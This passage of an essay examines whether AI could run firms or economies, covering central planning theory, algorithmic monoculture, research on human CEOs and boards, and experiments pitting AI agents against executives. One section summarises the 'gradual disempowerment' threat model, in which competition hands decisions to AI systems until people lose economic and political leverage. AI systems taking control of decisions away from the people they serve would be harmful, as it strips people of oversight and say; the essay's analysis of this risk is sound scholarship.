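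Their model describes a headquarters and its local managers, such as those of a café chain. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes. If nobody else can acquire this knowledge, she should own the café. Ownership lets her profit from what she learns even if she falls out with headquarters, so she puts in more effort, and headquarters puts in no less. This restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of ownership.

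Once AI can pass her knowledge to headquarters, the benefits of coordination may matter more. Let λ be the number of times more that her extra effort yields when headquarters directs the cafés together. Let α be the share of the yield from her effort that she could obtain without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is sure to create more value if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could obtain half the yield alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5. Now suppose that there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them. If the cafés are alike, the condition becomes

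λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and the same α, λ has to exceed 3.2 if headquarters can keep track of five cafés, but only 1.6 if it can keep track of all ten. An AI whose only effect was to let headquarters process more information would therefore strengthen the case for central control.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for managers who try less hard after they lose control, but not for managers who mislead headquarters. A manager who expects to lose her café once the system has learned what she knows has a good reason to mislead headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig address computing and unstated knowledge, but not Fernández-Villaverde's main objection, which is about honesty.

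Their evidence comes largely from retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at the Mrs. Fields cookie chain told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Most of this growth came before modern AI, and large chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk. The retailers also plan inside a market. Walmart can see what suppliers and rivals charge, but a planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult, so Mises's objection still holds on this point.

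In the published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto points out that in a franchise much of the unstated knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the branches follow a manual. If AI can pass on that knowledge too, a café owner may no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also objects to drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they still expect central control wherever coordination matters most. Who is right may depend on whether many competing developers sell good AI cheaply or a few keep the best of it for themselves.

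Even a successful central system might use up the knowledge it depends on. Hayek's shopkeeper learned about her customers because she had to decide what to order. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who learn about their own circumstances and, in doing so, add a little to shared knowledge. In the model, AI agents that give tailored advice weaken people's reason to learn, and in the worst case shared knowledge gradually disappears. So far this is a theoretical possibility that no one has measured.

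### If delegation succeeds

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about what happens if AI does make better decisions. They expect AI systems eventually to choose investments and suppliers faster and more accurately than people. Firms that insist on close human supervision would then lose business to firms that do not. A board that preferred human managers might still replace them for fear that a rival would do so first.

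Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on human participation. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People can use this dependence as leverage by striking or boycotting. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage, even without an AI rebellion.

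Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People might be richer than today, through dividends or a basic income, but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues do not think making each AI do what its developer intends would be enough to prevent these outcomes, because competition could still push people out of one decision after another.

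*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, agrees that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, and that power may pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. But it questions how these people would lose power too if the AI systems stay loyal to them. A comment on the forum LessWrong's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by promising to feed people.

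A shareholder who no longer understands the company can still collect dividends and ask a second AI to check the one running it. Someone who lives on wages would be much worse off, having lost both their income and the power to strike. The replies therefore give more reason to doubt that everyone would lose power than that most people would.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory on sociological grounds. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with each loss of influence making the next more likely. Real societies argue over new technologies and organise against them, and he expects the anticipation of advanced AI alone to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but answer that companies made rich by AI would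 use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the loss of influence would happen smoothly, but he does not show that resistance would succeed.

### Many firms using the same model

A society could keep its markets and still lose some of their advantages if most firms asked the same AI what to do. Suppose 100 firms each forecast demand and are typically wrong by 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the average forecast is typically wrong by only about 1 percent. But if they all use the same model, the average is wrong by 10 percent, as a single planner's forecast would be.

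Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In an invented example, two firms are each hiring one person, choosing in random order, and one applicant is far better than the rest. Each firm's interviewer has a 50 percent chance of recognising her, independently of the other, so there is a 75 percent chance that one of the firms hires her. If both firms instead use an algorithm that recognises her 70 percent of the time, that chance falls to 70 percent, because when the algorithm misses her, both firms do.

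| Method | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| A uses the algorithm, B an interviewer | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, both do worse than they did with interviewers, because neither can catch the other's mistakes.

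The loss in this example is fairly small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that this may often be the case. It sets an upper limit on the total loss in a hiring market when firms follow shared advice in their own interest, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. Whether this holds in other models of shared algorithms is an open question.

Even when the total loss is small, it can be large for a person whom every firm rejects. When firms use separate interviewers, an applicant whom one firm misjudges has another chance. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether AI systems that share components make the same people lose out repeatedly. Systems trained on the same data reliably did, but results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model and depended on how developers had adapted it to each task. Companies that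 use the same AI might therefore avoid some shared errors by adapting it differently.

Fernández-Villaverde, who otherwise prefers markets to planners, notes that similar algorithms may also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Variety would help against both problems, but firms may not provide it on their own. In the hiring example, the best result comes when one firm keeps its interviewer, but that firm would be better off switching to the algorithm.

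## How well human executives and boards decide

Whether a firm gains by replacing an interviewer, a chief executive or a board with an algorithm depends on how good the human decisions were. Economists have measured the decisions of executives and boards for decades, mostly from the records of real companies rather than from business games in which people play against AI. They have found large differences between executives, and some mistakes so regular that a simple rule could correct them.

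### How much a chief executive matters

A company's profits depend on its industry and its luck as well as on its leader. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate these influences by following about 500 top managers who each worked for at least two large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Their model treats a firm's result in a given year as

firm's usual level + effect of the year + firm's current circumstances + manager's effect + unexplained remainder.

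If a firm borrows more than usual under a certain manager, and so does the next firm she joins, the model attributes the extra borrowing common to both firms to her. Adding managers to the model explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in what firms did, and about eleven points more of the variation in how many companies they bought. Managers in the top quarter raised the return on assets (profit as a share of everything the firm owns) by about three percentage points, and those in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

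Bertrand and Schoar do not claim that the managers caused all of this, because boards do not hire at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for someone with a record of buying companies.

Luck can also be mistaken for skill. Suppose all chief executives are equally good, but chance typically moves a firm's return by 6 points from one year to the next. Over a four-year tenure, the average return will typically be 3 points above or below normal, and the chief executive may get the credit or the blame. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2016) replaced real firms' performance with random numbers and showed that earlier studies had credited chief executives with the effects of chance. Chance is less likely to explain Bertrand and Schoar's findings on style, because managers who borrowed more at their first firm tended to do so at their second.

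A chief executive's death comes closer to an experiment, because the board does not choose its timing. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that firms' policies changed no more than usual after such departures. An earlier version, presented in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 firms and found no unusual change in profitability either. Policies did change when outside events had not forced the departure, which suggests that boards pick a new leader for changes they already expect.

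Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) have since explained part of the disagreement in *Good and Bad CEOs*. They found 449 chief executives of listed American firms who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Over the four days around a sudden death, the firm's shares fell by an average of 1 percent relative to expectations, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The average was small because large gains and losses cancelled out. In a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13 percent, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11 percent. Fee and colleagues had combined sudden deaths with slower ones, and Jenter and colleagues also found no unusual spread in performance after the slower deaths.

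The reaction depended partly on who had died and what kind of firm they ran:

| Groups compared | Change in share price, first group | Change in share price, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 / over 65 | −3.4% | +4.4% |
| Young founders / old founders | −5.9% | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of firms / largest third | −6.7% | +1.6% |
| Firms listed in the last six years / longer ago | −4.0% | +0.7% |

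Investors seem to have judged well. Over the next three years, the third of firms with the worst share-price reactions had a failure rate 8.5 percentage points higher than comparable firms, while the third with the best reactions had a rate 5.7 points lower.

These reactions show that many boards had kept a chief executive whom investors valued less than the likely successor. Boards that won't replace a poor leader with an available human may be no quicker to appoint an AI. Because investors were comparing the dead executive with a likely human successor, their reactions don't show how either would compare with an AI.

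Estimates for ordinary changes of leadership are smaller. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022. To allow for luck, the study compared real changes of chief executive with fake ones assigned at random to firms that kept their leader. A better chief executive raised performance by 3 percent, and a worse one lowered it by 2 percent.

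Some of the loss comes from putting capable people in the wrong firms. *CEO-Firm Matches and Productivity in 42 Countries* (Dahlstrand, László and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a mismatch can lower a firm's productivity by up to 20 percent. Software might help match executives to firms without running the firms itself. *Contextualized CEO Effect* trained neural networks on text about chief executives' careers and their firms' circumstances. In cases outside the training data, the text explained 3.54 percentage points more of the variation in performance, after accounting for the usual measures of ability.

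### A trial of better management

Much of management is routine, such as recording defects and counting stock, and many firms do it badly. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of better management in Indian textile firms. Consultants from a large international firm diagnosed problems in all the plants, then spent four months helping only some of them fix those problems. Productivity in the plants that got help rose by 17 percent in the first year.

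According to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by roughly $325,000. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at the full commercial price, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

The firms could have made these changes long before. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that many owners had never heard of daily factory meetings, and that some knew other companies measured defects but did not believe doing so would raise their own profits. Competition had not driven the badly run firms out of business, partly because the better-run ones lacked the managers they needed to grow.

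An AI adviser could plausibly reduce ignorance of well-known methods at very little cost. But the plants that received only a diagnosis rarely adopted the more complex practices, and a chatbot's list of recommendations is more like that diagnosis than like four months of help. The trial was also small, with 20 firms of about 300 employees each (Bloom 2011, *Does management matter?*). Companies that already record their defects would have less to gain.

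### Forecasts and takeovers

If finance chiefs are well calibrated, the ranges they give with 80 percent confidence will contain the true figure about 80 percent of the time. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 such ranges over ten years, all forecasting the return on the American stock market. The actual return fell inside the range only 36 percent of the time. If returns follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return 80 percent of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms.

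The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answers at the same time is predicting the same return, and a single crash can make hundreds of them wrong together. But *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in a longer survey, with 14,800 forecasts by finance chiefs over 12 years. The ranges were again far too narrow, although the forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average. Executives gave considerably wider ranges after a miss, so they do learn from their mistakes. A company could also keep a record of its finance chief's misses and widen the ranges itself, without AI.

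Overconfidence costs more when it leads a company to buy another one. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) measured chief executives' overconfidence by how they handled their own stock options, which let them buy their company's shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Executives' careers already depend on the company, so a cautious one would use the options once they were worth enough and invest the money elsewhere. Some instead held on until the last moment, typically losing money, and Malmendier and Tate classified them as overconfident.

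Among 394 large American firms between 1980 and 1994, overconfident chief executives had 65 percent higher odds of making an acquisition than other chief executives. If the others had a 10 percent chance of buying a company in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15 percent chance. Shares also fell more when overconfident chief executives announced acquisitions, losing an average of 0.90 percent over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12 percent for the others. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million.

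The difference was largest in companies that had enough cash to pay for the purchase themselves. An overconfident executive thinks the market undervalues his company, so he is reluctant to issue new shares, and a shortage of cash can keep him from making a bad acquisition. Malmendier and Tate doubt that these executives had good news that nobody else knew, because that would not easily explain why the executives lost money on their options or why investors disliked their takeovers. They add that overconfidence may help a firm in other ways, for example by making a timid manager willing to take risks.

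These executives believed they were serving their shareholders, and they kept their own money in the company, so Qin's argument for a machine without private interests does not apply to them. An AI without private interests could still overestimate the gains from a merger.

### Wages and executive pay

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) found in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* that within five years of a chief executive with a business degree taking over, wages fell by 6 percent in the United States and 3 percent in Denmark, relative to firms run by people without such a degree. The labour share, the part of a firm's income that goes to its workers, fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. In an American firm with an income of $100 million after paying for materials, this would move $5 million a year from workers to owners. Output, investment and employment grew no faster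 than before.

Wages at firms that hired business graduates had not been on a different path beforehand, which suggests that these firms were not already in decline. The results also held when the graduate replaced a manager who had retired or died. Acemoglu and colleagues also used the influence of role models, who had led some Danes to choose a business degree for reasons unrelated to their views on wages. They conclude that business education changed how managers treat workers, rather than merely attracting people who were less inclined to share profits.

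The managers ran firms of the same size with the same growth but divided the income differently, which a test of competence would miss. A shareholder might call the difference an improvement. The study suggests that managers learn a rule for dividing money during their training, without anyone at the company having voted for it. The developer of an AI manager could pass on such a rule in the same way.

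Boards set executives' pay. In principle, pay should reward what the executive contributed, so the head of an oil company should not earn more merely because the world price of oil has risen. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, found that a dollar of profit from luck raised pay as much as any other dollar of profit. This fits their suspicion that some chief executives have gained control of the process that sets their pay.

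The finding may be partly out of date. In American data for 1997 to 2016, pay for luck appears in the first decade and declines in the second, when companies had to disclose more about executive pay. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* offers a defence of the practice. Many bonuses depend on the board's discretion, so executives have to trust the company to pay them. The paper argues that a company can keep such promises more easily in good times, so it may make sense to pay more then, even if they are due to luck.

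A board that mistakes a high oil price for good leadership would misjudge an AI chief executive too, and might give it more authority after a lucky year.

### Choosing directors

An algorithm can choose a director for a vacant board seat using much the same information as the board. In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning* (2021), Erel, Stern and colleagues trained algorithms on past appointments to predict how much shareholder support new directors would receive, then tested them on appointments outside the training data.

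Such a prediction is easy to check for a director who got the job. Showing that the board should have chosen someone else requires knowing how that person would have done, and shareholders never voted on people who were not appointed. For each vacancy, Erel and colleagues therefore assembled a pool of people who had joined the board of a smaller nearby company at around the same time. These people were evidently willing to serve as directors and would probably have accepted a seat at the larger company. The study used the votes they received at the smaller company as a proxy for the votes they would have received at the larger one.

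Directors who the algorithm predicted would do badly did perform poorly compared with this pool. They were more likely to be men, held more directorships and had larger networks than the people the algorithm would have selected. Companies with weaker governance were more likely to nominate these low-performing directors.

The method assumes that votes at one company are a fair guide to votes at another. Suppose Dan joins a large company's board with 85 percent of the vote, while Eva wins 97 percent at a smaller company. Dan's shareholders may have been angry about a failed merger and would have voted against Eva too. Comparing each director with others on the same ballot partly corrects for this, but it doesn't show that Dan's company should have chosen Eva. She might have declined the seat, or the board might have known that she was difficult to work with.

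Votes are also a poor measure of what a director does, since shareholders cannot see into the boardroom. In their 2018 draft, Erel and colleagues used the company's profitability as a second measure, but a single director seldom has much effect on profitability. Because the algorithm learned from shareholders' votes, it is good at predicting their judgement of a director, which may be mistaken.

Even so, the warning signs were there before the appointment. Some boards may have missed them, but others may have wanted a well-connected colleague who would not challenge the chief executive, as the link with weak governance suggests. Boards that wanted such a colleague would have little use for a better algorithm, which is what Enriques and Zetzsche would expect.

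### What the record leaves out

Researchers mostly study what companies record, so their research largely misses the tasks that employers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model could not measure. If a chief executive persuades a bank not to call in a loan, or stops a dangerous product before its launch, the accounts may look like those of an uneventful year. The accounts also don't show that suppliers gave the company credit in a crisis because she had kept her word for ten years.

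*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) provides the nearest evidence, from Danish firms whose chief executives went into hospital. Profitability and investment fell, most of all in growing or family-controlled firms and in industries that rely on skilled staff. There was no similar effect when other senior executives went into hospital. So colleagues could not easily stand in for the chief executive, but it is unclear whether the declines came from losing the chief executive's decisions or relationships. An AI could take over the decisions more easily than the relationships.

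The record of human mistakes is also weak evidence of how often a given AI would make them. A language model's forecast ranges, for example, might be as narrow as the finance chiefs'. To find out, researchers would have to collect forecasts from both on the same day and wait for the result. They could not fairly use old data, because the model may have been trained on text that describes the outcomes, such as the crash of 2008.

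An AI could make fewer mistakes than a manager and still lose more money. Suppose each makes 100 decisions. The manager makes 20 mistakes that cost $1 million each, for a total loss of $20 million. The AI makes only five, but one costs $30 million and the others $1 million each, for a total of $34 million. Studies of average performance would need to cover a great many decisions to reveal such a rare and expensive error.

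A company would also be replacing its own chief executive, who may be far better or worse than average. An AI exactly as good as the average human chief executive would have helped some of the firms in Jenter and colleagues' sample and seriously harmed others.

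## AI against human executives and boards in controlled comparisons

Experiments can give people and an AI the same company, information and goal, so they come closer than records of past executives to showing how an AI would do in an executive's place. Researchers have run such experiments on the job of a chief executive and on the work of a whole board, and the AI did better on most measures both times.

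### The Cambridge car-industry game

Between February and July 2024, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School had 344 people run a virtual car company. The players were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. The game imitated the American car market, using real data on sales, prices and shocks such as Covid-19. Each round represented a financial year, in which a player chose from more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to raise the company's market value (the total worth of its shares) and keep their job for as long as possible. A virtual board set performance targets and could dismiss them.

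OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the same game. *AI as boss*, from heise online, reports that it beat the two best students and the two best managers on almost every measure, designing cars that buyers wanted while keeping costs low. But it adapted badly when the game's pandemic cut demand, and the virtual board dismissed it sooner than any of the students. After its early successes, it had pursued short-term growth and profit as hard as it could. The best students had grown more carefully and left themselves more room to adapt.

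Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports the researchers' conclusion that AI cannot take on the full responsibility of a chief executive but can improve planning and help prevent costly mistakes. The researchers think severe disruption calls for human intuition and foresight. The bank managers' results count against this explanation. Like GPT-4o, they chased aggressive short-term growth, heise online reports, and the board dismissed them sooner than the students. A later summary by Cambridge Judge Business School contrasts the AI with human executives "who build in strategic flexibility", but in this game it was the students who did that, not the managers. A company would have had little reason to choose those managers over GPT-4o.

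GPT-4o's lead over the four people is impressive because they were the best of 344, but four is a very small comparison group. Some of them probably owed their place to luck, and another round of games might have produced other winners. None of the managers ran a car company for a living. Players also chose from a menu of decisions, so they never had to talk a union out of a strike or persuade a supplier to wait for payment.

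One of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, founded Strategize.Inc, which designed the game, and another worked there. The firm benefits from the attention a striking result brings, though this doesn't make the result wrong. Outsiders would need to examine the game to judge whether it rewards the same decisions as the real car market. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and newer models may prepare better for a slump.

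### Six human boards and one AI board

In November 2025, Harvard Business Review published an experiment by researchers at INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots discussed the same business case, with the same agenda for a two-hour meeting. The AI directors followed standard board procedure and interacted through a structured memory system, according to INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*

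Independent human experts and AI systems then assessed the boards on eight criteria:

- the quality of the decisions
- how readily the company could carry them out
- collective learning
- the directors' participation
- the use of facts
- the fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- the depth of exploration
- the performance of the chair

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports that the AI board did better on almost every measure. Both the human and the AI assessors thought that the human boards kept discussing their options without settling on a strategy. The human directors made little use of the papers they received before the meeting, while the AI directors cited figures from those papers and resolved discrepancies between them as they went. The AI directors also turned their decisions into concrete steps and planned for changes in circumstances.

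The assessors found the AI board weaker in informal and personal matters, such as building trust. In Nanyang Business School's *What if AI sits on the board of directors?* (2026), Angie Low, who studies corporate governance, explains why this might cost a company money. Managers take bold risks only if they trust the board to distinguish a sensible gamble that failed from bad management. If they don't trust an AI to do this, they may choose safer options. An AI board could perhaps earn their trust by judging them fairly for several years, but a two-hour meeting cannot show whether it would.

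The study included six human boards, which give some idea of how much human boards differ, but only one AI board, so it can't show how much AI boards differ. An AI board no better than a typical human board would still have come first out of seven about one time in seven by luck. Its lead on almost all eight criteria is weaker evidence than eight separate wins would be, because the assessors were judging the same meeting each time, and a board that impresses them with its use of facts will probably impress them with its decisions too. The researchers also used only one case, and the AI board might have done worse with a hostile takeover or a chief executive whom staff accuse of fraud.

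AI assessors are questionable judges because language models tend to favour text that language models have written. The human experts agreed with them about the quality of the decisions, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. But style may have influenced the human experts too. People in meetings interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, which seems worse in a transcript than it did in the meeting, while chatbots write tidy paragraphs. The researchers could reduce this problem by having someone rewrite every transcript in the same style before the assessors see it.

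A more serious limitation is that no company carried out the decisions. The ratings measure how good a discussion looked, and one that looks good can still end in a bad decision. Suppose two boards are each deciding whether to buy a rival whose accounts are false. The first votes to buy and sets out a timetable and a list of savings, so it would score well for clarity and practicality. The second would score badly if it spent two hours going over the same points because something in the accounts bothered one director, even though the delay might save the company from a bad purchase.

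The Institute of Directors New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* describes a real board that disagreed with its AI adviser about a €600 million reserve. The AI treated the reserve as money to optimise. The board kept it because it let the owning family refuse a takeover or outside investors, and get through a bad year without being forced into a decision. One company's story proves little, but the advice resembles GPT-4o's play in the car game, where the AI also put a low value on something that a company needs only when things go wrong.

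Human boards could gain part of the AI board's advantage by reading their papers. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD, one of the two lead researchers, told Stern that AI could summarise the papers for directors and work out alternatives that management had not proposed. It could also alert the chair when one director has talked too long and another has not spoken. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund had already gone further by making an AI system a voting director in October 2025. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94 percent believed that AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members, though a single weak director would be enough for a chief executive to agree.

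### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a 2026 model. The nearest substitute is a simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Eleven models each acted as finance chief of a consumer lender for up to 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month, the model could close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do neither. New money took one to six months to arrive. If the company's cash fell below zero, the run ended with a score of zero. Otherwise the score was five times the last year's revenue, plus the remaining cash, minus $5,000 for every request for information.

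Two finance professionals played the same game. Both kept the company going to the end, and their average score was almost twice the best model's. Only 16 percent of the models' runs lasted the full period.

| Finance chief | Runs that survived | Average score | Months spent closing the books | Months spent seeking money | Months with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | $152.2 million | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
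| Qwen3.5-9B, the best model | 80% | $78.8 million | 28.1% | 13.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1 million | 10.0% | 7.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 99.1% |

Most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad. The professionals had built up cash in the first 20 months, while most models had kept little more than they started with. GPT-5.4 investigated the company's position at the beginning and then did almost nothing until the money ran out. Larger models were not reliably better finance chiefs, since Qwen3.5-9B scored nearly five times as much as a Qwen3.5 model 44 times its size.

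Two people are again too few to represent a profession. The spread of the published figures implies that one raised about $110 million without borrowing and the other about $304 million, half of it debt. Their years of experience match those of the two experts who checked the simulator for realism, and if these were the same people, they knew more about the game than the models did. Han and colleagues also tried only one way of turning the models into agents, and GPT-5.4 might have stayed active in a different set-up.

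AI did much better in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which players at different points of a supply chain order beer from one another. Deliveries take time, so players who panic about a shortage order too much and end up paying for excess stock. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) compared AI agents with teams of Georgia Tech students, whose costs averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. The most successful set-up, in which extra software coordinated agents built on the model Llama 4 Maverick, had costs of roughly $1,060, or 67 percent less. However, the students were not supply-chain managers, and simple ordering formulas can also beat most human players, so a company that wants lower stock costs may benefit more from a formula than from an AI manager.

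Forecasting new ventures is closer to a chief executive's work, because no formula gives the answer. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested forecasts on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Models compared the projects in pairs and ranked them by how much money they were likely to raise. The study also collected forecasts from 346 experienced managers and three investors with business degrees. It measured how well each ranking matched the eventual results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

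The human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put nearly four out of five pairs in the right order, where guessing would get half right. All the projects had started after the models' training ended, so no model could have read about the results. Picking the best of several models afterwards overstates its ability a little, but luck cannot easily explain why several models beat every human score. This is stronger evidence of good judgement than the ratings of the AI board, but only of judgement about which projects will attract money, since none of the models had to run a project afterwards.

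### AI as an adviser

In two randomised trials with real businesses, people still made the decisions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, restaurants and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Half the owners, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 mentor for advice over WhatsApp, and it answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide. Because both groups got some help, neither had much more reason than the other to please the researchers by reporting good results.

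On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The trial was large enough to rule out a big average gain like those in earlier experiments, where AI helped people with narrower tasks such as writing business documents. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the mentor than without it. The others may have done about 15 percent better, although the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the loss.

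The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that the difference came from which advice the owners chose to follow, and apparently not from their questions or the mentor's answers. The researchers' 2024 draft had suggested that the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that these owners lacked the judgement to filter out bad advice.

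The other trial had more encouraging results, but it tested something different. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 young, fast-growing companies. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to advanced AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

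The companies that saw these case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group, and they wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment. Because both groups had AI, these gains reflect the value of knowing where to use it, not the value of having AI advice. The founders still decided what to do with that advice.

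The gains in revenue were also largest among the top tenth of companies. Suppose, for example, that in a group of 100 companies, 90 earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $11,000 each, for a total of $200,000. If the case studies raise the top ten companies' revenue to $29,000 each and do nothing for the rest, the total rises 1.9-fold to $380,000. The trial's actual gains may have been less concentrated, but only about a third of the companies had any revenue at the start, according to a blog summary by Buteau, so a few successes could greatly affect the average.

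### From advising to deciding

It is tempting to conclude that an AI whose advice raises profits by 15 percent should simply run the business. The Kenyan trial doesn't support this, because it measured the advice after a human had filtered it. Suppose the mentor makes four suggestions to a shopkeeper:

| Suggestion | Effect on monthly profit, in shillings |
|---|---|
| Stock a product that regular customers ask for | +3,000 |
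| Open an hour earlier | +1,000 |
| Cut all prices | −2,500 |
| Pay for more advertising | −2,500 |

A shopkeeper who follows only the suggestions about stock and opening hours gains 4,000 shillings, while one who only cuts prices and advertises loses 5,000. If the AI ran the shop and carried out all four suggestions, profit would fall by 1,000. The AI might choose better than that, perhaps even better than the first shopkeeper, but nobody can tell from a trial in which it never made the choice.

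In the Kickstarter tournament, teams that combined people with AI did no better than the best model alone, which is evidence against assuming that human filtering always helps. But the people in the tournament were judging projects from outside, while a Kenyan shopkeeper knows her customers and can see things that the AI cannot. Whether a human should make the final decision may therefore depend mainly on what the human knows that the AI does not. A company would have to test this for each kind of decision, because it might be right to give an AI the final say on forecasts but not on prices.

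Trials inside established companies are rarer. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, brought ChatGPT into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian shoemaker with revenue of $85 million. The meetings took place as the firm was deciding to close its Austrian factories and outsource all production. ChatGPT suggested questions for each agenda item and set out arguments for and against outsourcing. The researchers judged the effect by interviewing the two brothers who run the firm. The brothers could say whether they found the advice useful, but the trial could not establish whether their decisions improved, because it included no similar firm that did not use ChatGPT.

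### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, participants would make their decisions before anyone knows the results, as they did in the Kickstarter tournament. If a simulation uses past events, researchers can at least disguise them, as Han and colleagues did by removing company names and calendar dates.

A retail chain with 120 similar branches could test this further by randomly assigning 30 branches to each of four arrangements for two years: a manager alone, a manager with an AI adviser, an AI alone, and a fixed set of simple rules. The managers would be ordinary branch managers whose pay depended on the results, rather than students or the best players picked afterwards. The AI would get the same information and budget as the managers. The owners would have to state the goal in advance, and outside observers would record outcomes the goal left out, such as accidents, resignations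 and late payments to suppliers.

Rare disasters would still be hard to detect. Suppose the AI has a 2 percent chance each year of ruining a branch it runs. Testing it in 30 branches for two years would provide 60 branch-years of data and a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one such disaster. A 90 percent chance would take 114 branch-years. These figures assume that the branches fail independently. If the AI's weakness appears only in a recession, all 30 branches could do well for two good years and then fail together. The test would therefore have to last through a downturn or include simulated ones.

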